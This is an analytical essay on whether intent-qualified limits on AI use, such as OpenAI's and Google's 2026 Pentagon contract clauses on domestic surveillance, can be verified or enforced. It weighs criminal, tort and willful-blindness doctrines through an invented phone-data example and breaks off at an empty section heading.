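# Whether restrictions on AI use that depend on the user's intent can be verified or enforced

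## Usage clauses that turn on intent, and the case against them

Companies that supply AI systems usually limit what customers may do with them. Some of these limits contain an intent qualifier, a word or phrase such as "intentionally", "deliberate" or "for the purpose of" that restricts a ban to acts done with a certain state of mind. The best-known example appears in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published parts of its agreement with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War). On 2 March 2026 the company announced two new sentences. Under the first, its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of American nationals or U.S. persons (in American surveillance statutes, chiefly citizens and lawful permanent residents). In the second, the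 Pentagon "understands" this limit to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

### How the OpenAI clause came about

OpenAI and the Pentagon signed their agreement on 27 February, and OpenAI published the first excerpts a day later. Under the published terms, the Pentagon could use the system "for all lawful purposes". Intelligence work involving private information had to comply with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional bar on unreasonable searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and Pentagon directives requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The terms also barred the Pentagon from using the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked what "unconstrained" meant,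 and according to whom.

The words "private information" caused more trouble because, according to Axios' *Scoop*, they left the Pentagon free to run the system on location records, web browsing data and financial details bought from data brokers. OpenAI had announced its deal just after the Pentagon's talks with a rival, Anthropic, collapsed over similar limits. After employees protested and users boycotted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to the Pentagon to rework the text. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a memo in which he conceded that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

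The amendment closed one gap by naming purchased data. But its ban covers only intentional surveillance, a condition that the February ban on "unconstrained monitoring" did not have.

The full final contract is still secret, so it is hard to say how the new sentences fit into it, and every reading of the clause, favorable or critical, rests on excerpts that OpenAI chose to publish. Axios reported on 2 March that nobody had formally signed the new sentences. Six months later an OpenAI spokesman told reporters for The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the signed agreement reflected the company's restrictions, but he described them as a ban on "mass domestic surveillance" and did not repeat the March wording. The Intercept had sued for the contract papers and received more than 400 pages. In a document dated 27 February, the government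 had blacked out the whole section headed "System Oversight". Another document called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this document was a draft and that they dropped its language. A government lawyer had first confirmed it as the executed version, then withdrew the confirmation, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

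Even the published excerpts are open to dispute. The first of the new sentences begins "Consistent with applicable laws". Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that these words could either reinforce the ban or make it conditional. If they make it conditional, the Pentagon has promised little more than to obey the law as it interprets it. She leans towards this second reading because the rest of the published text also defines its limits by reference to existing law and policy. The Pentagon's bargaining position also supports that reading, since the Secretary of Defense had instructed his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days.

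### Google's clause

Google signed its own agreement for classified work on Monday 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information, a news site, reported the wording, and Reuters repeated it in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post but said it could not verify it. Under the reported terms, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons. A condition at the end of the sentence makes an exception for use that humans suitably oversee and control. Google must help adjust its safety settings at the government's request and has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner, according to *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for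 AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

OpenAI's wording concerns the intent of the person who uses the system, whereas Google's concerns what the parties intend the system to be for. Stating that purpose does not promise that nobody will use the system for something else. Google's clause also says "should", which lawyers commonly read as advice, rather than "shall", which creates a duty. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told The Information that the phrase carries no legal weight and marks such uses as unwelcome without making them a breach of contract. The condition about human oversight may also apply to surveillance as well as to weapons, in which case the clause would not even discourage mass surveillance under suitable human oversight.

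Bullock thought OpenAI's text was stronger than Google's. In an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI's seemed to give "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of mass surveillance, while Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract than was known of Google's, and that other terms might undermine the guarantee.

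### Four ways to write a restriction

A drafter can prohibit an AI system from being used against Americans without mentioning intent. Restrictions differ in what they apply to, and therefore in what someone must find out to show a breach.

| Restriction | Short example | What shows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| By act | "No analysis of purchased location data" | What the system did |
| By effect | "No output that reveals an American's movements" | What came out, and about whom |
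| By purpose | "No use for the purpose of tracking Americans" | Why the person asked |
| By user | "No use by the National Security Agency" | Who was asking |

Real agreements mix limits based on intent with limits based on who the user is. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon includes sentences on intentional surveillance, and OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance-law specialist, asks in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) whether anything stops an excluded agency from having another part of the Pentagon run the task for it. To settle that question, an investigator would need to establish who sent a request and on whose behalf, but not what anyone hoped to achieve.

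Verification means finding out whether a restriction is being kept, and enforcement means stopping, punishing or undoing a breach. Either can exist without the other. A company might learn for certain that a customer has broken the terms but have no power to act. It might also install a filter that blocks every request involving bought location data, which would prevent the forbidden use and a good deal of permitted use without the company learning why anyone had asked.

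### The phone-data case

Suppose the Pentagon buys location data on one million phones, 10,000 of which belong to Americans. An analyst knows that some of the phones belong to Americans but not which ones. She asks an AI system to find suspicious travel in the data. If the system flags one phone in 500, regardless of the owner's nationality, she gets a list of 2,000 phones, about 20 of them belonging to Americans, with a record of where each has been.

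If the contract had banned analyzing purchased location data, she would have broken it as soon as the system ran. She would have broken a ban based on effect when the 20 Americans' travel histories appeared on her screen. A ban based on the user would have depended only on which agency employed her.

With an intent qualifier, the answer depends on what she wanted. She may have been looking for couriers of a foreign armed group, and would have left the American phones out had she known how. The 20 histories are then a by-product that she foresaw but did not want. Surveillance lawyers call this incidental collection, which means gathering one person's data as a foreseen by-product of lawfully targeting someone else. Or she may have wanted to know which Americans had been visiting a certain country, and phrased the request broadly to avoid attention. In that case, the same list is what the clause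 forbids. She could have typed the same words in both situations, and the system would have returned the same 2,000 phones.

Numbers of this size are plausible. Laperruque notes that US Special Operations Command, which runs the military's commando forces, bought bulk location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. He calculates that if only 1% of those users were American, the military was collecting sensitive location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "intentional" or "deliberate" tracking as OpenAI's terms use those words. The 1% is his assumption, and is also the share of American phones in the invented case.

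### The sceptical argument

Critics of the two agreements have raised separate objections, some about the wording and others about secrecy or remedies. Together, these objections form an argument with four premises. In this argument, "the provider" is the company that supplies the AI system and sets or negotiates the restriction.

1. The intent qualifier leaves foreseen but unwanted surveillance outside the ban.
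2. What the ban still covers looks the same, in the queries, as permitted use.
3. The provider often cannot see the queries.
4. A provider that suspects a breach has no workable remedy.

The sceptic concludes that nobody can verify or enforce such a clause.

The first premise is about what "intentionally" means. A person acts with purpose when she aims to bring about a result, and with knowledge when she is practically certain that it will follow, whether or not she wants it. If "intentionally" covers only purpose, the courier-hunting analyst does not violate the restriction, however many Americans turn up in her results. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" without a definition of domestic surveillance that covers foreseeable by-products, or procedures for dealing with them. EFF has the same worry because the US government has maintained for years that mass surveillance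 of U.S. persons happens only incidentally, while it is targeting people abroad. Laperruque expects the government to say the same of purchased data, which it assumes from the start will include some Americans. Courts and statutes have addressed at length whether "intentionally" excludes known side effects.

The next premise concerns evidence. The analyst's request is dual-use, meaning it serves a legitimate or a harmful purpose equally well, and nothing in its text shows which purpose the analyst has. The first premise makes this problem worse. If the clause banned an effect, 20 Americans in the output would prove a breach. Once it permits unwanted by-products, the same 20 prove very little, because an innocent search would also have turned them up. Tillipman observes that compliance then depends on how the parties characterise a use rather than on what the use does. The premise that requests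 don't reveal their purpose is a strong one, though, because it has to hold for whole series of queries as well as single ones. An analyst who is really after Americans must at some point pick them out of the list.

A company may also be unable to see how its AI is used. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that the Pentagon's classified networks are not connected to the public internet, and that Google cannot see what users ask or what the system answers on them. More than 600 Google employees made this their central objection in a letter to the company's chief executive, writing that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Anthropic has faced the same difficulty. When Bloomberg asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in a particular airstrike on Iran, he said he did not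 know, The Intercept reports.

OpenAI has said publicly that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated the terms, "as with any contract". Tillipman replies that termination withdraws the technology altogether and comes after the contested use has happened. Disputes with the government take months or years to resolve.

The first premise alone shows only that the ban is narrow, and somebody may still be able to check a narrow ban. The second and third are each an obstacle to verification on their own. A provider that reads every query learns little if guilty and innocent queries look alike, and even an incriminating query is no help to a provider that never receives it. An opponent who wants to show that a provider can verify the clause from its users' queries must therefore defeat both premises. The third premise is also qualified by "often", but the conclusion is not, so the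 sceptic has to rely on the second for deployments in which the provider does see the queries. The fourth would prevent the provider from enforcing the clause even if verification worked perfectly, but it does not apply to a restriction that operates through software before any dispute arises.

OpenAI answers that last point in its defence by saying that it runs the system on its own cloud, with safety software under its control and security-cleared staff involved, and can therefore "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross its limits. If so, the third premise fails for OpenAI's deployment, though it may still hold for Google's. Some outside lawyers also saw value in the new wording, which Bullock called "a significant improvement over the previous language with respect to surveillance". Tillipman, despite her doubts about the word "intentionally", accepts that technical controls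 may prevent a forbidden use at the moment it matters, which contract terms cannot do. In a longer academic paper, Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control over its own deployment may constrain the Pentagon more in practice than the express contractual limits Anthropic had sought.

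## What "intentionally" means: purpose, knowledge and foreseen side effects

American law has no single definition of "intentionally". Criminal codes tend to equate it with purpose. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as battery and negligence, a person also intends a result if she knows that her action is substantially certain to cause it. The sceptic's first premise is that the intent qualifier leaves foreseen but unwanted surveillance outside OpenAI's ban. That looks true under the criminal definition and false under the tort one.

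### The criminal definition

The *Model Penal Code* is a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962 for states to adopt or adapt. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), its provisions on guilty states of mind have influenced American criminal law more than any of the Code's other provisions. Section 2.02 sets out four levels of culpability. At the top two, the test for an act or its result differs from the test for a surrounding circumstance, such as the victim's age or who owns a piece of property.

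| Level | For the act or its result | For a circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | It is the person's "conscious object" to act in that way or cause that result | She is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists |
| Knowingly | She is aware that she is acting in that way, or that the result is "practically certain" | She is aware of it |
| Recklessly | She "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave | The same |
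| Negligently | She should be aware of such a risk, and her failure to see it is a gross departure from reasonable care | The same |

Suppose a landlord burns down her building for the insurance money, practically certain that the caretaker asleep inside will die. Under the Code, she kills him knowingly but not purposely, because his death is not her aim. Section 1.13 defines "intentionally" as "purposely", so she does not kill him intentionally either. Pennsylvania's statute, *General requirements of culpability*, reaches the same result. It calls the highest level of culpability "intentionally" and defines it with the phrase the Code uses to define "purposely", "conscious object".

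The Code seldom requires purpose. If a criminal statute names no state of mind, recklessness is enough, and if it uses "wilfully", knowledge is normally enough. A drafter who wants to cover foreseen side effects can write "knowingly". The Pentagon's lawyers could therefore argue that using "intentionally" in a contract reflects a choice of the narrower word. But even criminal law does not always equate intention with purpose. In an English murder trial, a jury may find that the defendant intended to kill if he knew that death was virtually certain.

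### The tort definition

In 1951, five-year-old Brian Dailey moved a lawn chair, and Ruth Garratt fell and broke her hip when she tried to sit where it had been. The trial judge found that Brian had not meant to hurt her or play a prank, and dismissed her claim for battery. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), the Supreme Court of Washington sent the case back because the judge had not clearly decided what Brian knew. If he knew "with substantial certainty" that she would try to sit there, he intended her contact with the ground, even though he had no wish to injure or embarrass her. The court added that someone who realizes only that an act carries "a very grave risk" may be negligent or reckless, but does not intend the result.

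The American Law Institute kept this rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of civil liability. Under section 1, as quoted in CALI's *Intent*, a chapter of an open casebook for law students, a person intends a consequence if she acts with the purpose of producing it or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". CALI adds that it is often easier to determine what someone knew than what she intended. The same would be true for an AI provider. The seller's description of a dataset may show that the analyst knew it contained data on Americans, but it won't show why she searched it.

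Even within tort law, courts do not always apply the tort definition of intent. Simons (2006), in *A Restatement (Third) of Intentional Torts?*, explains that the new Restatement puts purpose and knowledge in separate subsections so that courts and legislatures can adopt only one where that seems appropriate. He cites an Ohio appeals court that refused to treat second-hand smoke as battery based on knowledge alone.

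### The phone-data case under both readings

If "intentionally" in OpenAI's clause requires purpose, an analyst breaches the clause only if she aims to surveil Americans. If knowledge is enough, she also breaches it when she is practically certain that her search will surveil them.

The analyst hunting couriers knows that the data includes Americans. Suppose it covers 10,000 American phones and the system flags one phone in 500, each independently. The chance that no American appears on her list is then 0.998 to the power of 10,000, or about two in a billion. Even without calculating this, she can be practically certain that some will appear. She is cleared if "intentionally" requires purpose, but not if knowledge is enough. The last three rows below change the facts so that the analyst is less sure what the data contains.

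| The analyst's state of mind | Purpose reading | Knowledge reading |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to learn where Americans have traveled | Breach | Breach |
| She wants couriers and knows that Americans will appear in the results | No breach | Breach |
| She thinks it highly probable that the data includes Americans and avoids checking (willful blindness) | No breach | Probably a breach, since courts often treat this as knowledge |
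| The seller has told her that it removed American phones; she realizes that it may have missed many, and searches anyway (recklessness) | No breach | No breach |
| She assumes that all the phones are foreign, without reading the seller's description, which mentions American ones (carelessness) | No breach | No breach |

Even under the broader reading, the ban does not cover reckless or careless surveillance, for the reason the Washington court gave in Brian Dailey's case. Both columns of the table are also oversimplified.

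The knowledge reading may not cover the courier-hunting analyst after all. Tort lawyers have long struggled with knowledge that is only statistical. A manufacturer that sells millions of power tools knows that some buyers will get hurt, but courts do not treat it as having intentionally injured them. Simons quotes the Restatement's proposed solution, which limits the substantial-certainty test to harm to "a particular victim" or to a small class of people in a localized area. He calls this imperfect but "a good start". The analyst knows that about 20 Americans will appear on her list, but each American has only a one in 500 chance of being on it. She resembles the manufacturer if surveillance means ending up on the list. But if it means having one's movements analyzed, all 10,000 Americans are certain to undergo it, and her lawyer could argue only that 10,000 scattered people are not a small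 or localized class.

Reading "intentionally" to require purpose may not clear the analyst. Under the *Model Penal Code*, purpose requires a conscious object only for acts and results, and awareness is enough for circumstances. The analyst wants the system to examine the movements of a million phones. If examining them is surveillance, then surveillance is her object, and the fact that some of the owners are Americans is a circumstance she is aware of. Similarly, a man who punches someone he knows to be a police officer purposely assaults a police officer, even if the quarrel is about a parking space. The Pentagon's lawyers would reply that the forbidden act is "surveillance of U.S. persons," and that her object must have been to surveil U.S. persons specifically. The Code gives no test for separating an act from its circumstances, so quoting it would not settle the argument.

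The Code also treats a conditional purpose as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. An analyst who plans to open the Americans' travel histories if any of them look interesting would therefore breach the clause even if "intentionally" means purposely.

### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect distinguishes intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defense. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. It usually sets four conditions: the act is permissible in itself, the agent aims at the good effect, the harm is not the means of achieving it, and the good outweighs the harm.

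The classic thought experiment compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a town to kill civilians, so that the enemy loses heart and surrenders. The other bombs an arms factory, and the blast will kill just as many civilians living next door. Both pilots are certain that the civilians will die. Under the doctrine, only the terror bomber intends the deaths, because they are his means to victory. If the civilians somehow survived, his plan would fail, but the other pilot's would still succeed. The same test separates the two analysts. If the data had contained no American phones, the search for couriers would have gone just as well, but the analyst looking for Americans who had visited a certain country would have found nothing.

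The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out a problem with the test. The terror bomber could say that he does not need the civilians to die, only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. On that description, their deaths are a side effect that even he does not intend. Defenders of the doctrine reply that some results are so close to what a person aims at that she cannot claim not to intend them. They have not agreed on how close a result must be, and this difficulty is known as the problem of closeness.

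An analyst who wanted to find Americans who had visited a certain country could redescribe her aim in the same way, by saying that she was looking for anyone who had visited and that their nationality was incidental. A critic can also use redescription against the analyst who wanted couriers. A system can pick out unusual journeys only if it has some information about ordinary ones. If it learned what was ordinary from the whole dataset, the Americans' records were part of the means, and double effect treats a chosen means as intended. I think the critic's argument is weaker than the analyst's defense, because the search never needed those records to be American. But people who agree on every fact can still disagree about which description of her aim is right.

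### The 2002 memo on torture

The US Justice Department once relied on the same distinction in advice to the White House about interrogation. A federal statute defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering". In August 2002 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, concluded in *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* that severe pain must be the interrogator's "precise objective". On this reading, an interrogator who knew that severe pain would result but had another objective lacked the required intent. The office cited a Supreme Court opinion that distinguishes acts done "because of" a given end from acts done "in spite of" their foreseen consequences.

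An interrogator who hurts a prisoner to make him talk is using pain as a means, so on the usual account of double effect he intends the pain. But if "intentionally" requires that the pain be his "precise objective", he can describe his objective as getting information instead.

The Office of Legal Counsel conceded that its point was theoretical. It wrote that juries may infer intent from the circumstances and would "in all likelihood" do so if a defendant knew what his actions would produce. That concession would help OpenAI less than it would help a prosecutor, because federal contract disputes do not go to juries and an analyst with a plausible foreign target has an innocent explanation for the same results.

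The Justice Department announced in June 2004 that it was withdrawing the memo. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004) replaced it entirely and rejected its claim that "severe" pain had to match the pain of organ failure or death. The office declined to define specific intent precisely and warned against using it to approve conduct that might otherwise be torture. In a footnote, the office said it had reviewed its other opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe that any of their conclusions would change.

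Critics of the OpenAI clause can fairly cite this episode as evidence that government lawyers, advising in secret, have read an intent qualifier very narrowly. It is weaker evidence about the word "intentionally", because the statute said "specifically intended" and the lawyers accepted in the 2002 memo that knowledge would have been enough if the statute had required only general intent.

### What the qualifier changes in a contract

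A party to a contract normally breaches it by failing to do what it promised, whatever its state of mind. A supplier that delivers late is in breach even if it did its best. Without "intentionally," OpenAI's sentence would prohibit using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, and one honest mistake might breach it. The Pentagon had reason to resist such a promise, because large foreign datasets often include some Americans' data.

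The word "intentionally" excuses accidents whether it means "on purpose" or "knowingly", but it excuses by-products that the user expected only if it means "on purpose". A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI did not distinguish the two cases in an interview for The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, predicting that the department would do as it liked and then say "whoops, sorry, didn't mean to". An analyst who had mistaken an American's phone for a foreigner's could use that excuse under either meaning, but an analyst who knew beforehand that Americans would turn up in the data could use it only if "intentionally" means "on purpose".

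A judge would ask what the parties meant by their words, since neither the *Model Penal Code* nor the Restatement of Torts governs a contract. OpenAI has some evidence on its side. It announced that the new language "makes explicit" that its tools will not be used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, and it left out the word "intentionally". Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, had already said the agreement did not permit analysis of Americans' data bought in bulk from data brokers. Courts sometimes hold a party to the other side's meaning if it knew that meaning and signed without objecting, and Axios reported that nobody had formally signed the new sentences when OpenAI announced them.

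The argument also applies in reverse, because OpenAI knew that the Pentagon was insisting on "any lawful use". The unpublished part of the contract may also rule out using outside statements to interpret it. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that the company and the Pentagon might understand the contract differently.

### The words around the qualifier

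The phrase "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" in the first new sentence leaves unclear what the user must intend. If "intentionally" applies only to "used", it excludes little more than accidents, such as an automated job sent to the wrong system, because anyone who types a request uses the system intentionally.

Jurors faced the same ambiguity in *Villa v. Derouen*, a 1993 Louisiana case that CALI reprints. A welder sprayed gas from his torch at a colleague as a joke and burned him. The jury asked the judge whether the law required intent to do the act or intent to cause the harm, then found no intentional tort. The appeals court reversed because the law required the welder to intend only the contact, not the burns. In OpenAI's case, the second new sentence leaves less room for this argument because it applies "deliberate" directly to "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring".

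Tillipman's concern was that the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", makes the ban conditional on existing law. The phrase may also affect the meaning of "intentionally". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the same sentence cites, forbids agencies to "intentionally target" Americans under one of its main programs, yet lets them keep much of what they collect on Americans incidentally. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the contract uses the word in the same sense. OpenAI says that the agreement refers to surveillance laws "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published text supports this better for weapons than for surveillance. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but cites the surveillance statutes only by their ordinary names, which lawyers use to mean the statutes as amended.

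The second sentence says "the Department understands" rather than "this limitation prohibits". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, has argued that a government lawyer could use that difference, since the drafters could have chosen the plainer wording and did not. Carson co-founded a political group that receives some of its funding from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. His point is fair, but the phrase also helps OpenAI, because a department that has put its understanding in writing will find it hard to claim later that it understood something else. The sentence also does not say that deliberate tracking is the only thing the limitation prohibits.

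The published excerpts don't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". Laperruque points out that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not what agencies later do with it, even when they search it for a particular American. Carson told The Intercept that he doubted the Pentagon would count building dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases as surveillance. He has also suggested that "tracking" and "monitoring" might require persistence over time, in which case a single question about who visited a mosque and then booked a flight would be neither.

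If these narrow definitions are right, an analyst could set out to learn where Americans had been without breaching the clause, however a court read "intentionally". But the definitions fit the second sentence poorly. That sentence covers the "procurement or use" of commercial data, and the word "use" would add almost nothing if surveillance meant only collection. In the phone-data case, the analyst asks only one question, but the answer is a record of each person's movements over time, which most people would call tracking.

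### The first premise on the wording alone

The clause's defenders mainly point to its explicit mention of commercial data. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the original wording left open questions about new forms of legal surveillance and that the update addressed them, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. Bullock is right on either reading that the new wording was a significant improvement, because an analyst who sets out to track Americans with purchased location data now appears to breach the contract.

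The mention of commercial data does not settle what "deliberate" means, though it would help the defenders more if it did. They could argue that agencies buy location data in bulk, seldom with one American in mind, so a ban on deliberate tracking through purchased data must cover bulk data to have any point. But the ban also has a point on the purpose reading, because it covers an official who buys a single citizen's records and an analyst who searches a bulk dataset for Americans. It need not cover an analyst who searches the same dataset for couriers.

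Tillipman thought the amended wording was better than the old, but said that "intentionally" left the government a large loophole. The text gives good reason for her concern, because the drafters qualified the ban twice, with "intentionally" and "deliberate", and tied it to surveillance law that tolerates incidental collection. The Pentagon would probably adopt the purpose reading, and a court could reasonably accept it.

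That still does not fully support the sceptic's first premise. The clause does not expressly permit foreseen surveillance, and a court could also reasonably follow the tort definition or give weight to OpenAI's public statements. The premise would be safer if it claimed only that the clause does not clearly forbid surveillance that the user foresees but does not want. To prove a breach from the 20 Americans on the analyst's list, OpenAI would have to establish that knowledge is enough, that statistical knowledge counts, and that analyzing purchased data is surveillance, while the Pentagon would need to win on only one of those points.

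## Willful blindness, and knowledge divided among people and machines

Even if "intentionally" covers surveillance that a user merely knows will happen, an agency might stay outside OpenAI's ban by deliberately not finding out. The analyst in the phone-data case cannot do this, because she already knows some of the million phones belong to Americans. But another agency could buy the same file, strongly suspect it includes Americans, and make sure nobody checks. American courts call this willful blindness and usually treat it as knowledge.

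### The test for willful blindness

The US Supreme Court set out the test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check its design for patent problems but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's. He found none. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its US patent, a claim that requires proof that Pentalpha knew their sales infringed. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before it heard about SEB's first lawsuit, but the Court upheld the verdict against it by eight votes to one. Justice Alito could think of no reason for withholding the copying from the lawyer except to "manufacture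 a claim of plausible deniability".

Under the Court's test, a willfully blind person believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness requires neither, and negligence requires even less. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The justices found this too weak on both counts, because a known risk may be well short of a high probability and indifference requires no effort to avoid learning the fact. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), this was the first time the Court had held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge.

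An agency would meet this test if it believed that a file very probably included Americans and asked the seller to delete the column showing where each phone was registered. An agency that suspected the file might include a few Americans, and did not care, would be reckless at most. The harder case to classify is an agency that thinks the file very probably includes Americans but never asks.

Two drug cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suggest that not asking can count as knowing. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a stranger in Tijuana offered Charles Jewell money to drive a car into the United States. Agule recounts in *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant* that Jewell's friend was suspicious and wanted no part in it, but Jewell looked the car over briefly and agreed. He noticed a secret compartment in the trunk but did not try to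 open it, and customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana inside. The court held that a person acts "knowingly" if he lacks positive knowledge only because he consciously avoided it.

The same court reaffirmed this rule in *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Border agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk of a car that Carmen Heredia had borrowed from her aunt. Heredia had noticed a smell of detergent and did not believe her aunt's story about spilled fabric softener. She testified that she suspected drugs only after she had passed the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over. The court thought a jury could disbelieve her about the timing and conclude that she had suspected drugs earlier and driven on without looking.

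Simons (2022) argues that *Heredia* does not require proof that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth, and that *Global-Tech* understates such differences between courts. The *Heredia* jury instruction did include the words "deliberately avoided learning the truth", and the Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, keeps them. But driving on, as in *Heredia*, is a much weaker form of avoidance than misleading one's own lawyer, as in *Global-Tech*. The agency that never asks would probably be willfully blind under *Heredia*, but could argue under *Global-Tech* that it had made no active effort to stay ignorant.

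The judges in *Heredia* also disagreed about motive. The majority held that it does not matter why someone avoids the truth, provided that she had a real choice. Judge Kleinfeld would have required a motive to escape criminal responsibility. He pointed to FedEx, which must know that a few of its packages contain drugs but leaves them unopened to save time and money. An agency could offer the same excuse, since sorting a million phones by nationality takes work. The majority answered him that if only a tiny share of packages contain drugs, it is not highly probable that any particular one does. But a carrier may be liable if it fails to investigate a package that leaks white powder.

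Given that answer, it matters which fact the agency is avoiding. With one phone in every hundred belonging to an American, the file almost certainly includes Americans, but any given phone probably belongs to someone else. An agency could therefore be willfully blind about the file without being willfully blind about a particular phone. But a phone that spends every night at the same house in Ohio is like the leaking package, and an analyst who reads its history and decides not to ask whose it is can hardly plead ignorance.

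### Why blindness does not supply a purpose

Courts ordinarily accept willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, but not for purpose. The *Model Penal Code* provision concerns knowledge that "a particular fact" exists, and the Ninth Circuit's instruction covers when jurors may find that a defendant acted "knowingly". The limit makes sense because willful blindness involves avoiding a fact one could check, such as what is in a trunk, and people don't learn their own purposes that way.

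So if "intentionally" in OpenAI's clause means "on purpose", an agency that avoids checking for Americans may still be outside the ban. It could even check and still be outside the ban, as long as it was looking for couriers.

Deliberate avoidance can show that a defendant knew what a conspiracy was for, but it cannot show that he meant to take part. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, drew this line explicitly in *United States v. Svoboda* (2003). Some authority seems to conflict with it. Conspiracy requires an intention to join in a crime, yet the Ninth Circuit's commentary notes that judges may give the deliberate-ignorance instruction in conspiracy cases. In *United States v. Wert-Ruiz*, the trial judge gave a similar instruction about the operator of a check-cashing agency charged with conspiring to launder drug money. That instruction concerned whether she had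 avoided learning that the money came from crime, which is a fact about the money, not about her intention.

In *Spurr v. United States* (1899), the Supreme Court wrote that "evil design may be presumed" if a bank officer purposely avoids learning whether a customer has the money to cover a check. "Evil design" sounds like a purpose, but Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, read the sentence to mean only that jurors may infer a wrongful intention from the circumstances.

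On Kennedy's reading, *Spurr* could still help OpenAI, because an agency that works to stay ignorant presumably has a reason. If the agency had the registration column deleted and then searched for visits to American mosques, the deletion would look like part of a plan to watch Americans. If it searched for couriers, the deletion would more likely show that it wanted to be able to deny knowing it was also watching Americans, which is different from wanting to watch them.

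If nationality is only a circumstance of the search, the *Model Penal Code*'s looser test for circumstances applies, and an analyst who believes that Americans are in the data may be surveilling them purposely even if she never confirms it.

Whether courts should go further depends on why they accept willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. They usually say that avoiding the truth is as blameworthy as knowing it. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argued in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) that many courts adopt too broad a version of this "equal culpability thesis", which he also examines in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He limits the thesis to people whose ignorance involves a serious enough failure of a duty to inform themselves. For an agency, much would then depend on whether it had a duty to check for Americans. The published parts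 of OpenAI's agreement don't directly state such a duty, though the surveillance rules they cite may impose one.

In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch argues that courts that treat willful blindness as knowledge because the two are equally blameworthy should do the same for reckless ignorance that is just as bad. That could cover an analyst who realizes that the seller may have failed to remove many American phones and searches anyway. The same reasoning gives little support for treating willful blindness as purpose, because it equates blindness only with knowledge, which criminal codes generally rank below purpose.

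Kennedy objected that "[w]illful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover a different state of mind because it seems equally bad. He did not persuade the other justices, but I think his objection has more force in a contract dispute. OpenAI would have to show that the parties meant "intentionally" to include deliberate ignorance, not just that deliberate ignorance deserves the same blame.

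### When a provider answers for its users

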